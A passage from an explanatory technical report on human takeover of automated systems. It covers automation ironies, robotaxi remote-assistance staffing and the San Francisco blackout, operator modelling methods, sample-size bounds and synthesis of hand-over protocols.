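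The prediction is the weak part of this proposal. Sensors on the wheel and pedals can show whether the driver is physically ready, but measures that might show whether the driver is paying attention to the road, such as heart rate, are still experimental and prone to noise.

The car can also slow down while it waits. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² during the 7 seconds, it covers 161 m and is travelling at 16 m/s when the driver takes over. This reduces the total distance from 285 m to 182 m. Synthesis can use the full distribution of response times as a model parameter, but the car still needs a fallback state in case the driver never responds.

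### Bainbridge's argument

A time budget is of little use if the operator has stopped paying attention or no longer knows what to do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised both problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest, and with watching the automation, which people do badly. Because operators no longer run the plant by hand, they also lose the skill and the up-to-date sense of its state that they need when the automation fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, in which people hardly ever intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

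Some recent figures support Bainbridge's claim about hard tasks. In early 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other developers of driverless vehicles described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. One of the seven, Motional, wrote that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share is now about 6 per cent because its cars have become better at avoiding them. Its remote staff now deal mostly with other problems, which the software can't yet solve. Motional doesn't report whether these problems take longer or lead to more mistakes, so the figures don't settle the point.

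The claim about watching has older and stronger support. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about a sixth of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later one. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. The result applies best to quiet control rooms and Level 2 cars, though a road is far more varied than Mackworth's clock. It applies less well to Level 3 cars, whose drivers may look away until the car requests a takeover. Those drivers can still grow drowsy, and Liang and colleagues list drowsiness and fatigue among the influences on takeover time.

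Over-reliance is a different problem because it can affect even an alert operator. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people carry out two manual tasks in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. People noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. The effect disappeared when watching the gauges was their only task. The participants had divided their attention sensibly for a system that usually worked, but this led them to miss failures. A designer who makes the automation more dependable should therefore expect operators to check it less.

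The evidence on skill supports Bainbridge only in part. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automation step by step. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even though many seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

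A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered four Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark polyps during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compares two periods rather than randomised groups, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Neither study concerns drivers, and a takeover experiment that lasts an afternoon is too short to measure how years of automated driving affect someone's judgement.

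Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or else practise on a simulator. A remote assistant who serves a whole fleet gets some of that practice on the job, because requests keep coming from different cars, but only with the common kinds of request. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car forward at 2 mph (3 km/h), off a fast road and onto the shoulder. According to Waymo's letter, nobody has ever used it outside training. The first agent who needs it will have to move a car beside fast traffic after practising only in exercises.

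### When many machines request help at once

Sharing assistants among many machines solves part of the practice problem, but a surge of requests can overwhelm a team as well as a single operator. Suppose 1,000 vehicles together send 100 requests an hour, each request takes one minute, and 3 assistants are on duty. About 1.7 requests arrive each minute and the team can handle 3, so each assistant is busy 56 per cent of the time. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary exponentially, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 13 seconds, and 70 per cent of requests reach an assistant immediately.

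Then a city-wide event raises requests fivefold to 8.3 a minute. The team still handles 3, so the queue grows by 5.3 vehicles a minute. After ten minutes, about 53 vehicles are waiting, and a vehicle that joins then will wait roughly 18 minutes. Even if the surge stops at that point, the team has spare capacity for only 1.3 requests a minute, so it needs another 40 minutes to clear the backlog.

This team looks overstaffed on an ordinary day, but it can absorb a rise of only 80 per cent. It would need at least 9 assistants to keep up with the surge, and most of them would have little to do the rest of the year.

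The estimate could be too high or too low. A waiting vehicle usually sends no second request, and some vehicles resolve their problem before anyone answers, so the queue grows more slowly. But a stationary vehicle can block others, which then request help too, and an assistant may need more than a minute for a situation that nobody has seen before.

### Remote assistance at robotaxi companies

The seven letters to Senator Markey give the fullest public account of how companies use such teams. All seven describe remote assistance as advice. The car's software keeps driving and is designed to reject a suggestion that it judges unsafe. The table summarises what else Aurora and the other companies disclosed.

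| Company | What remote staff can do | Staffing and workload |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | answer the car's questions, suggest a path | about 70 on duty for more than 3,000 vehicles |
| Tesla | advise, change the route, and as a last resort drive the car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) | about 7.5 hours of active work per shift |
| Zoox | monitor the fleet, assess a scene, suggest a path | puts fewer robotaxis in service when staff are stretched |
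| Aurora (lorries) | give information or advice | 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | suggest or approve manoeuvres | a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work |
| Motional | approve the car's plan or suggest another | one centre, in Las Vegas |
| Nuro | give limited, structured input | centres in the US only |

Waymo's figures come to about 43 vehicles per agent, although not every vehicle is on the road at any moment. The figures date from February 2026, when the company served six US cities. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that it had 13 operating areas by November, so the numbers have probably changed. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, and a more experienced US team handles collisions and other emergencies.

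Waymo stresses in its letter that its agents do not monitor cars. They wait in a pool, answer one request, usually within seconds, and return to the pool. This largely avoids the vigilance problem, since a request calls the agent's attention to the right car. It also means that nobody is watching when a car makes a mistake it does not detect. The car resolves most requests itself before an agent answers.

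The design depends on the agent being right as well as quick. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a case that federal crash investigators examined, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The software was supposed to reject unsafe advice but did not do so in this case.

That report also criticises the connection delay, which averaged about 100 to 300 milliseconds each way. Such delays matter a lot when driving a car remotely, but much less when answering a question while the car's own software handles the traffic. The time spent in the queue can be a thousand times longer than the connection delay. Outsiders can't estimate it because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

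A rough calculation shows why the missing number matters. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute. If 800 cars in one city each sent a request every five minutes, they would send 160 a minute, more than the whole worldwide team could handle. The most direct protection, described in Zoox's letter, is to monitor how busy the staff are and withdraw cars before the queue builds up.

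### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote agent for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The backlog delayed some responses, which added to the congestion. Waymo names the outage and the number of dark signals as the main causes of the gridlock.

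According to a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed at about noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 3 PM, Waymo began returning cars to the depot because the power had also failed at its own facilities. At about 5 PM, requests began to rise well above their usual volume and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or call them back.

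Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it doesn't measure how many cars were waiting for an agent. Waymo has not published that number or the length of the queue.

In normal service, a car that requests information usually resolves the problem before an agent responds. According to Waymo's filing, cars that requested confirmation at the dark signals waited until an agent dealt with the request, so the agent was in effect approving each action. Waiting is a reasonable precaution for one car at a quiet junction, but many cars waiting during a blackout obstruct the streets that ambulances need.

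The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) list 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 PM, after the suspension. This timing is consistent with a slowly clearing backlog, but the signals in some areas were also still dark.

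The surge can't explain everything. Soon after 2:18 PM, more than two hours before requests rose, a Waymo car blocked firefighters heading to the burning substation that had caused the outage, and they had to move it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, so some cars may have lost contact with the agents. In its own accounts, Waymo mentions only the backlog. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and attributed the slow answers on the hotline to the same surge. If so, one overload delayed both the cars' requests and the city's attempts to get the cars moved.

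Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo's explanation largely supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and it was still using them after the fleet had grown large enough for many cars to need an answer at once. There had also been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline during a city emergency without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA.

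Even with enough agents, answering requests one at a time may not clear a street. Some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking one another, so the order in which agents freed them mattered, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. An agent who handles one car's question and then moves on to a different car cannot see which car should be freed first.

Waymo has since made two changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In the 1,000-vehicle example, a company that reacted to the surge after two minutes instead of ten would have about 11 vehicles waiting instead of 53. Marking a region reduces requests directly, but it also removes some human checks in the conditions Waymo introduced them for. Waymo's evidence that the cars can manage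 without these checks is that the cars crossed thousands of dark signals that day.

Both changes apply only to dark signals. An earthquake or a large fire could trigger other kinds of request, and SFMTA wants regulators to require companies to write emergency plans suited to their fleet size and rehearse them with the city. The power cut also led police to direct traffic by hand at some junctions, and such junctions remain difficult for the cars. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its fleet in November 2026 for a software update, partly because of how the cars behaved at these junctions.

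## Building a model of the operator

A distribution of takeover times describes when the operator acts. Computing a control protocol also requires an operator model, which describes what the operator may do in each state and, if possible, how likely each action is.

### Why synthesis needs an operator model

The toy tank example showed the limits of the two simplest operator models. Treating the operator as an opponent who may do anything can make every guarantee impossible, and a fixed probability for the operator's actions may be wrong. Control engineers have often used a model close to the first. *Formal Models of Human Control and Interaction with Cyber-Physical Systems*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, criticises the field for "very impoverished human models", such as one that treats the human only as a disturbance.

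A better model excludes what the operator won't do and keeps everything they might do. Each exclusion makes a protocol easier to find, but the guarantee then covers fewer operator behaviours. Nayak (2026) points out in *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* that such guarantees rest on assumptions about how the controller interacts with its environment.

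The model must also be in a form that a synthesis algorithm can process, usually a finite automaton or a Markov model. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) combines three Markov models, one of the machine running alone, one of the human operating it alone, and one of how the operator's cognitive state changes in response to the machine's requests. The algorithm then balances the probability of meeting the specification against the effort required of the operator. Models of drone operators include fatigue in a similar way.

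### Fitting equations to measured behaviour

The oldest source is human-factors data. Since the Second World War, engineers have described pilots and gunners with the equations they use for mechanical controllers, a tradition reviewed by Scibilia, Pedrocchi and Fortuna (2022), in *Human Control Model Estimation in Physical Human–Machine Interaction*. The best-known result is Duane McRuer's crossover model. Let Y_p describe how the operator responds to an error at frequency ω, and Y_c how the plant responds to the operator. Near the crossover frequency ω_c, where the product of the two has magnitude 1,

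Y_p(jω) × Y_c(jω) ≈ ω_c × e^(−jωτ) / (jω),

where τ is the operator's effective delay. The right-hand side has roughly the same form for very different plants, because people adjust their own behaviour to compensate. With a sluggish plant, for instance, they anticipate more. An operator model measured on one plant is therefore wrong for another, and new assistance software can turn the same plant into a different one. Scibilia and colleagues consider it an open question how people adapt to unfamiliar dynamics.

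These equations also cover only part of an operator's work. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, distinguished skill-based behaviour, such as continuous steering, from following stored rules and from reasoning about unfamiliar events. The crossover model describes steering. An operator who takes over because the machine is in an unfamiliar situation may have to reason before acting, and no comparable equation describes that reasoning.

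### Inferring goals from recorded commands

The simplest way to model an operator from recorded commands is to copy them, which is called *behaviour cloning*. If the operator usually turned right at a junction, so does the model. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead looks for the goals that explain the commands. Ordinary reinforcement learning computes good behaviour from a reward, a number that scores each action in each state, while the inverse method infers the reward from the behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents inverse reinforcement learning as generalising better, since a goal can predict what the operator will do at a junction that isn't in the recordings.

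The designer chooses some features, such as a wheelchair's distance from an obstacle and from the exit, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. In the common maximum-entropy version, a run x has a probability proportional to exp(w · f(x)), where f(x) is the sum of the features along the run and w contains the weights. An algorithm guesses the weights, computes the resulting behaviour, compares its average features with those in the recordings, and adjusts the weights until the two averages match. The resulting strategy gives each action a probability. If braking has a long-run value of 2 and coasting a value of 1, the model brakes with probability e²/(e² + e), or 73 per cent. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, obtained their operator models this way from five people who steered a simulated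 wheelchair.

Several rewards can explain the same behaviour. A driver who keeps a two-second gap may fear a collision or may want to save fuel. Both explanations fit the recordings, but they predict different behaviour once the car can brake by itself, because the first driver might then follow more closely, while the second has no reason to. Extra assumptions can single out one reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites one such assumption, that the designer knows a strategy whose expected reward is zero in every state. For the tank's operator, this could mean assuming that doing nothing is worth the same whether the tank is nearly dry or comfortably full, which is hard to defend.

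The method also depends on an assumption about how people turn goals into actions, for instance that they choose better actions more often. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how much error in this assumption the method tolerates, and concludes that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors" in the reward. For example, a driver who brakes late because they misjudge distances looks like one who enjoys small gaps. The model can also be wrong about which options the person had, as when it treats an operator's failure to press the override button as approval, but the operator had never noticed the button. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes work on this problem to Freedman and colleagues.

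For synthesis, a wrong reward may do less damage than these results suggest. The algorithm uses the operator's strategy rather than the reward, and a wrong reward can still reproduce the recorded behaviour. However, the error appears in situations outside the recordings, and designers choose this method over copying the recorded behaviour to handle those situations.

### Simulating the operator's mind

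A cognitive architecture is a program that simulates perception, memory and action according to a psychological theory. One such architecture, ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), runs in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. In each cycle it processes what the simulated person perceives, selects a rule such as "if the lead vehicle is slow, attempt to overtake", and carries it out. It also limits the simulated person's memory and speed of movement. Designers can put a simulated driver through thousands of near-crashes, which they can't do with people.

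Other architectures cover other abilities. In their 2024 proposal *What Level of Power Should We Give an Automation?*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and colleagues list CASCaS, which researchers have validated in aviation and driving, and SEEV, which predicts where a pilot or driver will look. They argue that no single architecture captures enough of human behaviour and propose combining several.

These programs are too complicated for a synthesis algorithm, so somebody has to reduce them to a small model. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2019) does this by hand for an ACT-R driver on a motorway with one other car. Steering and speed control follow fixed equations, so the paper computes their results in advance and compresses a whole lane change into one step. The driver decides to overtake with probability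 e^(−αt), where t is the *time headway*, the gap to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed. With α = 1 per second, this probability is 0.37 at a headway of one second and 0.05 at three seconds.

The result is a Markov chain, from which a standard tool can compute the probability of a collision. Adding the choices of an assistance system turns the chain into a Markov decision process (MDP), for which the tool finds the assistant's best strategy. Eiras and colleagues suggest that α could come from data on real drivers. Their guarantee also depends on the other car moving predictably.

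### Learning an automaton from a simulated driver

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, automated this reduction. Their ACT-R driver follows another car along a single lane and repeatedly adjusts the acceleration a by

Δa = k₁ × Δh + k₂ × (h − h*) × Δt,

where h is the time headway, Δh its change since the last step, and h* the headway the driver wants. The first term responds to a gap that is opening or closing, and the second brings the driver back to the preferred headway.

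The learning algorithm is L*, published by Dana Angluin in 1987. It gives the simulated driver a sequence of headway levels, each one of four, and records which rules fired and what acceleration the driver chose. It stores the results in a table with one row for each past sequence and one column for each possible continuation. In the published excerpt, a driver who has just received level 1 responds to another 1 with an acceleration of 0, but a driver who has just received level 2 responds to a 1 with −3, which makes sense if the gap has just shrunk. Because the responses differ, the two histories need separate states. If two histories lead to the same response in every column, L* merges them into one state.

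Once the table is complete and consistent, L* builds a candidate automaton. In Angluin's theory, a teacher then confirms the candidate or supplies a counterexample. ACT-R has no such teacher, so Hajnorouzi and colleagues compared the candidate with the driver on random input sequences and used any disagreement to extend the table. The final automaton has 13 states and 52 transitions, one from each state for each of the four headway levels.

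This automaton is deterministic, so in a given state the same headway always produces the same acceleration. Real drivers vary, and ACT-R can simulate that, but the learned model can't represent it. It also can't distinguish two headways within the same level.

The researchers added the timing by hand and combined the driver with models of both cars, the sensor error and a controller. The tool UPPAAL then searched for a strategy that keeps the follower behind the leader until the follower reaches its destination. The resulting controller has three modes:

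- *Nominal*: there is no hazard, and the car applies the driver's acceleration unchanged.
- *Advisory*: the headway or the time to collision has fallen below a warning threshold, and the controller issues a hint that makes the driver reconsider.
- *Intervention*: one of them has fallen below a stricter limit, for example 1.5 seconds of headway or 2 seconds to collision. The controller forces the acceleration into the range from −3 to −1, so the car brakes.

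The requirement is weak, because a follower one metre behind the leader at motorway speed satisfies it. The paper describes the strategy as safe for all admissible human behaviour, where "admissible" covers only what the 13-state automaton can do.

#### Does the printed trace match the policy?

Hajnorouzi and colleagues print seven rows from a simulation. The gap in this table is the difference between the two cars' positions.

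| Gap | Headway | Mode | Driver chose | Car applied | Fits the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 | Intervention | 2 | −1 | braking does; the trigger is unclear |
| 15 | 2 | Nominal → Advisory | −3 | 1 | doubtful |
| 13 | 2 | Nominal | −1 | −1 | yes |
| 22 | 4 | Nominal | −2 | 1 | no |
| 15 | 0 | Intervention | 2 | −1 | yes |
| 12 | 1 | Advisory → Intervention | 0 | −1 | yes |
| 22 | 2 | Nominal | 0 | 1 | no |

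In two of the three purely nominal rows, the car accelerates although the driver chose to brake or hold speed. In the advisory row, the driver chooses to brake hard, the controller issues a hint, and the car accelerates. The hint may have changed the driver's mind, but a warning about a short gap should not turn braking into acceleration. The first row shows an intervention at a headway of 3. A short time to collision could explain it, but the trace doesn't include that value. The follower's position falls from 200 to 198 between the last two rows, so the rows are probably not successive moments of one drive.

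The explanation may be harmless, such as a misprint or columns taken from different time steps. The follower stays behind the leader in every row, so no row violates the safety requirement. But in all three doubtful cases the car does something riskier than the driver chose, and the trace doesn't support the paper's statement that the driver "retains full authority" in nominal mode.

#### What the study left undone

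The 2024 proposal warned that a learned model may be incomplete, which can make the synthesis result unsound. It proposed a refinement loop in which designers run the new controller with the full ACT-R driver, collect the runs that violate the specification, feed them back into the learning algorithm, and synthesise again. The 2025 study did not run this loop, so it doesn't establish that the controller is safe even with the simulated driver that the automaton models. It also involved no human drivers. The study demonstrates that the tools can work together on a small example, and it describes its evaluation as preliminary.

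### How many samples are enough?

A model based on real people needs enough data. Jansen and colleagues calculated the amount with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from the true value. If p is the true probability of an event and q is its share among n independent samples, then

P(|q − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²).

To keep this risk at or below δ, n has to be at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For an error of at most 0.1 with 99 per cent confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, so

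n = ln(2/0.01) / (2 × 0.1²) = 5.298 / 0.02 = 264.9,

which rounds up to 265 samples. Halving the error requires four times as many. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, give 1,060 for an error of 0.05. An error of 0.01 would take about 26,500.

An error of 0.1 is large when the event is rare. Suppose someone watches the tank's operator for 265 minutes and sees the outlet open in three of those minutes. The estimate is p = 0.011, and at that value the tank would run for five and a half days on average before it ran dry. But the inequality allows p to be as high as 0.11, which gives an average of 90 minutes. An exact binomial calculation suits rare events better and puts the upper limit at about 0.04, but that still gives an average of about 10 hours.

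The 265 samples are also enough to estimate only one number, in this case the probability that the operator completes the task safely, and not what the operator does in each situation. The wheelchair model has 2,304 states, so 265 commands leave at least 88 per cent of them without data. To estimate the probability of each of the four commands within 0.1 in every state, with 99 per cent confidence overall, the same inequality requires 722 commands per state, or about 1.7 million in total. Inverse reinforcement learning needs far fewer commands because it generalises from features such as distance, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover errors in that generalisation.

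The samples must also be independent. Jansen and colleagues count each command as one sample, but successive commands usually belong to the same plan. Suppose the 265 commands come from five runs of 53, and any two commands in the same run have a correlation of 0.2. By a standard formula from survey statistics, they are equivalent to 265 / (1 + 52 × 0.2), or about 23 independent samples. The possible error then rises from 0.1 to roughly 0.34.

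Finally, people change their behaviour once they work with the machine. Cubuktepe and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an operator who doesn't adapt to the assistance. In the tank example, an operator who learns that the machine refills quickly may open the outlet more often, and then even an estimate of p that was perfect is out of date.

Cubuktepe and colleagues examined operators who differ from the recorded one. In a model of a drone mission, they altered the operator's action probabilities by up to 0.5 and computed a new protocol each time. The corrections to the operator's behaviour stayed at about 0.1 or less, but the new protocols differed from the original by as much as 0.53. This suggests that a designer should record the operator again with the machine running and repeat the synthesis. The experiment doesn't show how safe the old protocol would be with the changed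 operator.

### Attention, fatigue and intent

Even an accurate model helps only if the controller can determine the operator's state. A sensor can measure headway, but attention, fatigue and intent must be inferred from their effects, and different states can have the same effect. A driver who faces the road may be thinking about something else, and one who brakes may have seen a hazard or be about to turn off. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even hands on the wheel and eyes on the road correlate only weakly with a safe takeover. Hajnorouzi and colleagues concede that cognitive states are "largely not observable", although the synthesis methods they build on assume that the controller can observe the full state.

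An invented example shows how this affects a guarantee. Suppose drivers are inattentive 5 per cent of the time, and a camera system correctly identifies 90 per cent of inattentive drivers but also classifies 10 per cent of attentive drivers as inattentive. A hand-over fails once in 1,000 times with an attentive driver and once in 5 with an inattentive one. If a proof assumes that the camera is always right, it gives a failure rate of 0.1 per cent for drivers classified as attentive. But about 0.6 per cent of those drivers are inattentive, so the true rate is 0.22 per cent, and more than half of the failures involve drivers the camera misclassified.

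Engineers can include such misreadings in the model, which then becomes a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP. Its controller acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden state, and updates it with every observation. The resulting guarantee accounts for the camera's errors if the designers know how often they occur. POMDPs are much harder to solve than MDPs, and no general algorithm can exist for some questions about them.

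Sun and colleagues estimate the hidden state from the driver's actions. Their simulated driver misjudges distances, is wary of fast-approaching objects and acts after a delay, and the strength of each limitation is adjustable. During a takeover, the software compares 20 versions of this driver with the real one over half a second, gives more weight to those that steer and brake similarly, and predicts the next three seconds. In the test, 41 young adults performed 1,312 takeovers at a simulated motorway work zone, and more than a quarter ended in a collision. In a sample of 200 collisions, the software gave at least half a second's warning in 89.5 per cent and at least two seconds' in 58.5 per cent. A version without the human limitations gave at least half a second's warning in 41.5 per cent and at least two seconds' in none.

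Every episode in that sample ended in a collision, so the percentages don't measure how often the software would raise a false alarm. The method also relies on the driver's steering and braking, so it can't determine before a takeover whether someone watching a film is ready to drive.

*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) computes a set of values that a driver's trust, perceived risk and workload could have, rather than a single best estimate. It uses a separate model of each driver, occasional self-reports and whether the driver is currently using the automation. In a simulator study with 20 participants, the sets agreed with all later self-reports for four people, but with only half of them for two others, whose behaviour had changed since the training phase. For two of the four people with full agreement, the sets covered more than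 a third of all possible values, which makes agreement easy.

A set of possible driver states suits safety proofs because a controller that is safe for every state in the set is safe for the driver's true state, provided the set contains it. With a wide set, the controller must treat almost every driver as the worst case, for example by slowing down early before each hand-over. Narrowing the set lets the controller interfere less, but the guarantee fails if the true state lies outside it, and the error goes undetected until a later action or self-report contradicts the estimate.

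## Synthesising a hand-over protocol

Once engineers know roughly how fast an operator responds, they have to decide when the machine should request help. The operator gains little from the automation if it asks in every unusual situation, and can do nothing if it waits until failure is certain. Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, use the specification to compute when the machine should ask. Their method takes a specification that no controller can meet, works out how the environment could force a failure, and has the machine request a takeover when the environment makes a move that leads to that failure.

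### Three parts and four criteria

The *automatic controller* is a finite-state machine that reads sensor inputs and sets outputs, such as the car's next position. The *operator* reads the same inputs and can set the same outputs. The operator can take over at any time, for instance by pressing the brake, and the operator's outputs then replace the automatic controller's. The *advisory controller* sends both a single signal, auto. While auto is true, the automatic controller may drive. When auto turns false, the operator has to take over.

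Li and colleagues derive four criteria from a 2013 policy statement by the US road-safety agency NHTSA, which describes cars that hand back control with a "sufficiently comfortable transition time". The operator's response time, T, is counted in steps of the model.

- *Monitoring*: the advisory controller decides from what has happened so far, including the environment's latest move, and never from a prediction.
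- *Minimally intervening*: the requests minimise a cost that combines the chance that the environment goes on to force a failure with the burden on the operator of being in control.
- *Prescient*: the request comes at least T steps before any unsafe state.
- *Conditionally correct*: the machine stays out of unsafe states while auto is true, and for T − 1 steps after it turns false.

### From an impossible specification to a request

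The method works on specifications in GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, a restricted form of temporal logic. A GR(1) specification says that if the environment meets some assumptions, the system meets some guarantees. Both the assumptions and the guarantees can include conditions on the initial state, rules about single steps, and *fairness* conditions, which require something to happen infinitely often. According to *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026), synthesis from full temporal logic can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The restriction to GR(1) removes one of the two exponentials.

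In each step of the synthesis game, the environment chooses the inputs and then the machine chooses the outputs. If the specification is unrealizable, the environment has a *counterstrategy*, a rule for choosing inputs that makes some guarantee fail whatever the machine does. In the toy tank, holding the outlet open is a counterstrategy. An ordinary synthesis tool stops there and reports failure, but Li and colleagues use the counterstrategy to find out when to call the operator:

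1. Draw the counterstrategy as a graph. Each node holds the current inputs and outputs and the counterstrategy's memory, and each edge is a move by the environment followed by a legal response from the machine.
2. Mark the failures. At a dead end, the machine has no legal response to the environment's next move. In a cycle, the environment can keep the machine going round for ever, so that some fairness guarantee never comes true.
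3. Contract each cycle to a single node, which leaves a graph without loops.
4. Remove every node within T − 1 steps of a failure, because a request from there would come too late.
5. Give each edge a weight. An edge into a failure weighs 1. Any other edge weighs p × l / c, where l is the length of the shortest path from the edge's first node to a failure, c is the number of moves the environment could legally make at that node, and p is a penalty that the designer sets low enough to keep the weight below 1.
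6. Find the *minimum cut*, the set of edges with the lowest total weight whose removal leaves no path from a starting node to a failure. Standard algorithms do this quickly.
7. Turn each cut edge into an assumption of the form "always, if the state is a, then the environment's next move is not b". Synthesise the automatic controller under these extra assumptions, and let the advisory controller set auto to false as soon as one of them breaks.

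If the environment has other counterstrategies left, the algorithm starts again with one of those. Step 4 has to be read slightly loosely. Both of the paper's examples cut edges that lead into the removed region, so those edges have to stay available to cut.

The main theorem is that the algorithm produces either a fully automatic controller or a shared one that meets all four criteria. The proof is a sketch and depends on two conditions. Every failure must lie at least T steps from every starting state, and the counterstrategy must be the fastest way to force a failure. If the environment had a faster route to failure, the operator could have fewer than T steps.

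"Minimally intervening" also has a narrower meaning here than the name suggests. Suppose the environment starts with two equally likely moves, one harmless and one towards trouble. After the move towards trouble, it again has two equally likely moves, one of which leads to a failure. Cutting the edge towards trouble triggers a request in half of all runs, while cutting the edge into the failure would do so in only a quarter. But the edge into the failure weighs 1 and the earlier edge always weighs less, so with T = 1 the algorithm cuts the earlier edge and calls the operator twice as often. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes the choice as one of caution, since a cut near the start prevents any later violation and a cut near the failure is less conservative.

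### The example with x and y

The paper's smallest example has one input, x, and one output, y. To make it concrete, let x mean that a car's camera can see the lane, and y that the car moves forward. The specification then has three parts:

- *Assumption*: again and again, the camera loses sight of the lane (always eventually not x).
- *Step guarantee*: whenever the camera can't see the lane, the car stands still (always, if not x, then not y).
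- *Fairness guarantee*: again and again, the car moves (always eventually y).

The counterstrategy is to keep x false forever, so that the car never moves. Its graph has three starting nodes, one for each combination of x and y that the step guarantee allows. From each of them, the environment makes x false, the machine has to make y false, and the game reaches a node that loops back to itself. This loop is the failure, so the algorithm cuts the three edges that lead to it. Each cut edge becomes an assumption: x must be true next if x and y are both true, if both are false, and if only x is true. Together, the assumptions cover every legal state, so they require that the camera never lose sight of the lane after the first step.

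This contradicts the designer's original assumption. No environment can satisfy both, so the new specification is trivially realizable, and any environment that behaves as the designer expected is certain to trigger a request. If x is equally likely to be true or false in each step, as the paper supposes, the request comes after two steps on average. Yet losing the view for one step does no harm, since the car could wait and move on later.

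The weaker assumption "always eventually x" would be enough to make the specification realizable, because the car could move whenever the camera could see. But no monitor can detect that this assumption has failed, since the view might still return however long it has been lost. The method must therefore use a stronger assumption than the task needs, so that a monitor can detect when it fails. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) acknowledges this trade-off and judges that extracting monitorable assumptions is feasible so far "in simple cases".

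The designer could also make the system tolerate isolated violations. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes *k-resilient* synthesis, in which the system still meets its guarantees if the environment breaks an assumption up to k times between quiet periods long enough for the system to recover. In this example, the system would not have to call the operator every time it lost a camera frame.

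The example also shows a slip in the definitions. Li and colleagues call a state unsafe if its values of x and y match those of a failure node, regardless of the counterstrategy's memory. Both values are false in the looping node and in one of the permitted starting states. Under a literal reading of the definition, the machine can therefore start in an unsafe state with auto set to true, which breaks the fourth criterion. Including the memory in the definition would fix this.

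### Following a car

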